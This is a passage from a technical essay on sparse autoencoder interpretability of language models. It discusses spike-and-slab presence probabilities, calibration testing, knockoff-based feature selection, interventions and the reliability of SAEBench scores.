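| Code | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.33 |

The new design therefore reconstructs activations about as well as the SAE, so any advantage would come from what its two parts represent. Lubana and colleagues separated the slowly and quickly changing components of the activations and measured their similarity to each code on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictable code scored 0.75 for the slow component, while standard SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37. In stories, predictable codes were also much more alike within an event than across events. These tests favour a code designed to change slowly, so they are better evidence that the design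 works as intended than that it reveals how the model computes.

An intervention gives some causal evidence. The model read a random walk on a small graph whose nodes were ordinary words, and learned from context which words could follow each other. For four of the nine words, replacing part of the model's activation with the predictable code for another word changed its next-word predictions in line with the graph. This kind of edit did not work with any of the other codes.

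Temporal Feature Analysis relaxes the independence assumption, but it is not a spike-and-slab model. Its predictable part has no gates, and its prior on the novel part still treats tokens as independent. An approach closer to spike-and-slab would keep the gates and make each feature's inclusion probability depend on the context, as in the French example. Tonolini and colleagues' input-dependent prior is similar, but they tested it on images and sensor data.

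### Inclusion probabilities that change

Context-dependent probabilities would also relax the fifth assumption, that ρ_i is constant. Lubana and colleagues estimated the *intrinsic dimension* of the activations at each position, roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary. It rose steadily through the text but stayed nearly constant in artificial data with similar statistics but no change over time. This suggests that later tokens need more features, although intrinsic dimension only indirectly measures the number of features present.

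If the number of active features rose from 50 early in a text to 150 near the end, a TopK SAE with k = 100 would activate 50 too many at first and 50 too few later. Lubana and colleagues also prove that when the number of features an SAE may activate is no larger than the local dimension, an SAE with low error must sometimes assign different sets of active features to almost identical activation vectors. In the NeurIPS version of their work, SAEs recovered concepts less well and reconstructed activations less accurately as the sequence went on.

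BatchTopK and JumpReLU already let the number of active features vary between tokens, but neither uses earlier tokens to predict which features will be active.

Some dense features may not fit the prior however ρ is changed. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found pairs of these features whose meaning seemed to depend on the text. In one passage, a pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference. They strengthened one side of the pair and asked a language model which side's examples the resulting text resembled. The answer was unclear in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same passage, and in 71% when they came from other passages. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that the pair represents a single abstract property that is hard to describe. But if the meaning does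 change with the context, a gate would show that the direction is in use without showing which property it represents.

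## What does a probability of presence add to an interpretation?

For each token, an SAE gives a list of active features without indicating which are doubtful. A spike-and-slab encoder would also give the probability γ that each feature is present. A researcher could use these probabilities to decide which features to report and to estimate how many of those are false positives.

### Choosing a cut-off

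Take a dictionary of 10,000 features and a token on which 60 features have γ = 0.99, 20 have 0.8, 40 have 0.3 and the other 9,880 have 0.0005. Suppose we report every feature with γ above 0.5. This gives 80 features, and each is absent with probability 1 − γ, so the expected number of false ones is

60 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.2 = 4.6.

We expect about 17 of the features we leave out to be present (40 × 0.3 + 9,880 × 0.0005 ≈ 17). A different cut-off would change the balance between present features left out and absent features included.

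| Cut-off | Features reported | Expected false | Expected missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 0.6 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 4.6 | 17 |
| 0.2 | 120 | 32.6 | 5 |

The best cut-off depends on the costs of the two errors. If a false feature costs a and a missed one costs b, reporting a feature has an expected cost of (1 − γ)a and leaving it out has an expected cost of γb. We should therefore report it when

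γ > a/(a + b).

Someone screening a model for a dangerous property might treat a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a probability cut-off of 0.2. Someone choosing features for an expensive experiment might treat a false feature as nine times as bad as a missed one, which gives a cut-off of 0.9.

Alternatively, we can limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported features that are false. We add features to the list in order of decreasing γ and stop before the average of 1 − γ over the list exceeds the limit. With a limit of 10%, the list could include the 80 features above and five of those at 0.3, for an expected 8.1 false features out of 85.

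Activation strength can't replace γ here, because, as in the earlier single-feature example, the same strength is weaker evidence for a rarer feature.

### Testing the probabilities

These estimates hold only if γ is *calibrated*, meaning that features with a γ near 0.8 are present about 80% of the time. Exact inference under a correct prior would guarantee this, but practical encoders use approximate inference and an imperfect prior. In the earlier example of two overlapping features that each had an exact γ of 0.73, the variational method gave one feature 1.00 and the other 0.06.

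Geneticists test calibration on simulated data, where they know which variants have an effect. *Bayesian variable selection regression for genome-wide association studies and other large-scale problems* (2011) groups variants by their inclusion probability and compares each group's average probability with the share of its variants that have an effect. The paper notes that the prior's settings affect this comparison but not its plots of statistical power. A method can therefore rank variables well and still give them the wrong probabilities.

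*Scalable Bayesian structure learning of directed acyclic graphs via Laplace approximation* (2026) reports a similar test on inferred links between variables. Links with probabilities above 0.8 averaged 0.99, but only 93.6% were real. Links with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.4 averaged 0.28, but only 6.7% were real, although this group had just a few dozen links. If our token's probabilities were wrong by similar amounts, about four of the 60 features at 0.99 would be absent instead of 0.6, and about three of the 40 features at 0.3 would be present instead of 12.

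*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a suitable dataset for testing feature encoders. It contains artificial activation vectors generated from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 features present at a time. Each feature has a gate and a Gaussian magnitude cut off at zero, as in a spike-and-slab model. But many of the gates depend on one another, because some features are correlated and others form hierarchies like "dog" and "animal". Researchers can therefore also use the data to test whether γ stays calibrated when the assumption of independent gates is wrong.

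A calibration test could start by giving the encoder the true dictionary, so that any error comes from the prior or the inference. It would run the encoder on many vectors, group similar values of γ, and compare each group's average with the share of features in that group whose gate was open. Repeating the test with a learned dictionary would show how much worse calibration gets when the directions are imperfect. This second test would first require matching each learned feature to a true one, and a learned direction that mixes several features has no good match.

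The groups at the low end should be narrow, because most features have a tiny γ. If the 9,880 features with γ = 0.0005 had a true probability of presence of 0.005, the expected number of missed features would rise from 17 to 61. A million cases with γ = 0.0005 should contain about 500 present features, enough to detect an error of this size easily.

The test should also measure how well γ separates present features from absent ones, because calibration alone isn't enough. An encoder that always outputs γ = ρ is perfectly calibrated if ρ is correct, but its γ carries no information about any particular token. The vsPAIR model came close to this failure because its gates hardly changed between images.

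Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured this separation for ordinary SAEs with the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of occurrences detected. The best SAE design reached about 0.88. Classifiers trained on the true labels reached 0.974, so the activation vectors contain information about presence that the SAEs do not use. SAEs that chose features one at a time reconstructed the activations best but detected features poorly.

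Good calibration on artificial data wouldn't prove that γ is calibrated on a language model, whose true features are unknown. But an encoder whose γ is poorly calibrated even when every feature is a known direction is unlikely to do better on real activations.

### Which features predict a label?

Researchers also ask which features help predict a property of a whole text, such as whether a film review is positive. We could use spike-and-slab regression for this, with the SAE's feature activations as the input variables:

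log odds of a positive review = α + Σ β_j z_j.

Here z_j is feature j's average activation over the review, and β_j is zero unless the feature helps to predict the label. The posterior probability that β_j is not zero, π_j, measures something different from γ. A feature has a separate γ for each token but only one π_j for the whole dataset. For example, the feature "this text is a film review" would have a high γ throughout the dataset but a low π_j, because it doesn't distinguish positive reviews from negative ones.

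The same rules for choosing a cut-off apply to π_j. Skinner and colleagues use a cut-off of 1/2, which gives what statisticians call the *median probability model*.

Split features can make individual probabilities misleading. Suppose two SAE features are nearly always active together and the label depends on what they have in common. The regression needs only one of them, so each might get π = 0.5 even though at least one almost certainly belongs in the model. A cut-off just above 1/2 would drop both. It is better to report the probability that at least one feature in the group matters. Geneticists use a similar tool, the *credible set*, which is a group of correlated variables that very probably includes a real effect. *Bayesian variable selection in a Cox proportional hazards model* (2025) reports credible sets alongside the individual probabilities.

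An approximation that treats the variables as independent can get the group probability wrong even when each π is right, as with the gates of overlapping features. In *Adaptive mixture variational inference for spike-and-slab regression*, Li, Golub and Lu (2026) instead average several simple approximations, each of which can represent a different explanation. Averaging reduced the errors in all 250 simulated datasets for which they could compute the exact answer. But with two groups of variables correlated at 0.99, the average error in the probabilities of the possible combinations was still 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1.

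Scarce labelled data is another obstacle. In one of Skinner and colleagues' low-data simulations, where 20 of 1,000 variables mattered, ordinary spike-and-slab regression had an F1 score of only 0.325. An SAE can easily have 30,000 features.

In *LinearPFN*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) took real input variables from social-science datasets but generated the outcomes themselves, so they knew which variables mattered. A researcher could test such a regression the same way on real SAE activations by choosing 20 features, generating labels from them and checking whether the regression finds those features. None of these three groups applied their regression to SAE features.

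### Selecting features with knockoffs

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls the false discovery rate for SAE features with a different method, *Model-X knockoffs*. The method creates an artificial copy of each feature, or knockoff, with the same statistical relationships to the other features but no additional information about the label. A feature that helps predict the label should then predict it better than its knockoff does.

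Enkhbayar used Pythia-70M and an SAE with 32,768 features at layer 3. The data were 4,096 film-review sentences with positive or negative labels, from a dataset called SST-2. Estimating how all the features vary together would have taken far more sentences, so he kept only the 512 with the highest average activation. He then fitted an L1-penalised classifier to these features and their knockoffs, and gave each feature the score

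W_j = |coefficient of feature j| − |coefficient of its knockoff|.

A feature with no real association is equally likely to have a positive or a negative score. The number of scores below −t therefore estimates how many scores above t come from such features. Enkhbayar set a target of 10% for their share of the selection. This gave a threshold of 0.158, which selected 129 features. For this threshold to meet the target, at most 11 features can have scored below −0.158.

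The 10% guarantee requires knockoffs that imitate the joint distribution of the features, but Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian. SAE activations are never negative and often exactly zero, whereas Gaussian knockoffs can be negative and are almost never zero. The guarantee does not strictly apply because the two are easy to tell apart. A spike-and-slab model of the activations could produce knockoffs with exact zeros, but it would also need to reproduce the dependence between features.

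The filter also excluded 98% of the dictionary, including features that are rare but highly informative. Seven of the ten highest-scoring features were active on more than half of the inputs, so the study provides little evidence about sparse features. It covers one layer, one small model and one random draw of the knockoffs. Its only reported accuracy, 77.4%, is on the training data.

A feature can fail to pass the threshold because its association is real but too weak to detect with 4,096 sentences, so the result doesn't show, as Enkhbayar concludes, that about 75% of the features tested carry no relevant signal. The 10% is also an average over repeated uses of the method, so a particular list of 129 features could contain more than 13 false ones.

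A simpler approach is to test each feature separately. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested 24,576 SAE features from GPT-2 and found 307 whose activation correlated with whether an answer was correct, after a strict correction for the number of tests. Testing features separately can select every feature in a split group, because each one correlates with the label. Knockoffs and spike-and-slab regression instead test whether a feature helps predict the label once the others are known.

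### Present, associated and used

Suppose a review mentions that a film is a sequel. The feature "sequel" may be present in the activation vector, and γ measures how certain we are of that. If reviewers dislike most sequels, the feature may also be associated with negative labels. But the network might classify sentiment from words such as "dull" and "wonderful", without using the "sequel" feature.

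We can estimate both presence and association by observing the network, though association also requires labels. To find out whether the network uses a feature, we need to know what happens when only that feature changes. This requires an intervention, such as *ablation*, which removes the feature's contribution, or *steering*, which adds a multiple of its direction to the activations.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that observations alone generally can't determine the effect of an intervention. In one of their examples, two quantities are always equal and the output depends only on the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect. Because the two never differ in the observed data, it is impossible to tell from that data which one the output depends on. The same limit applies to γ because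 it is computed from observed activations.

They then compared two kinds of prediction with the results of real interventions on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. One came from regressing the model's output on a feature's activation, and the other from the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in the activations. For ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted its direction correctly in 91–97% of cases and the regression in 17–35%. The regression did badly partly because it used only the last token, where many of the features were never active, and a prediction of no change counted as wrong.

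Gradients can therefore identify good candidates for intervention, but they describe only the effects of small changes. When Guo and colleagues steered with five times a feature's maximum observed activation, most gradient predictions were off by more than half their size. The experiments cover one layer per model and eleven simple tasks.

Interventions can mislead too if the SAE fails to detect the feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy network with known features. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 learned directions that matched a true feature never activated when that feature was present, compared with 17 of 22 in a deliberately poor SAE. Ablating such an SAE feature does nothing because its activation is already zero, but steering along the same direction still changed the output in some cases. An ablation with no effect therefore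 doesn't prove that the network ignores the property, so it helps to check first that the SAE feature is active when the property is present.

### Comparing features from different methods

Researchers would probably use SAEBench, the standard set of tests, to test whether a spike-and-slab encoder gives better features than an ordinary SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) shows that many SAEBench scores are too noisy or misleading for small comparisons.

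He ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. He used the variation to calculate how far apart two single-run scores must be for the difference to be reliable.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated explanations | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
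| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The sae-probes test uses 113 datasets to measure how well a few SAE features can predict known properties of text. The two tests that Chanin recommends avoiding, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, both rely on switching off features. They also fail in more basic ways. On synthetic data, spurious correlation removal scored a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation scores fell during training when 50 or more features were switched off, as if training made the SAEs worse.

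Even the better tests often fail to distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each. Seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants reliably, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, a different variant did best with each seed. This part of the audit used one language model, and three seeds are few for estimating variation.

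Adding a spike-and-slab prior to an existing SAE could be a similarly small change, so comparing the two versions would take more than one training run of each. None of the six SAEBench tests in the audit measures the calibration of γ, so measuring it would require a separate test on data with known features.
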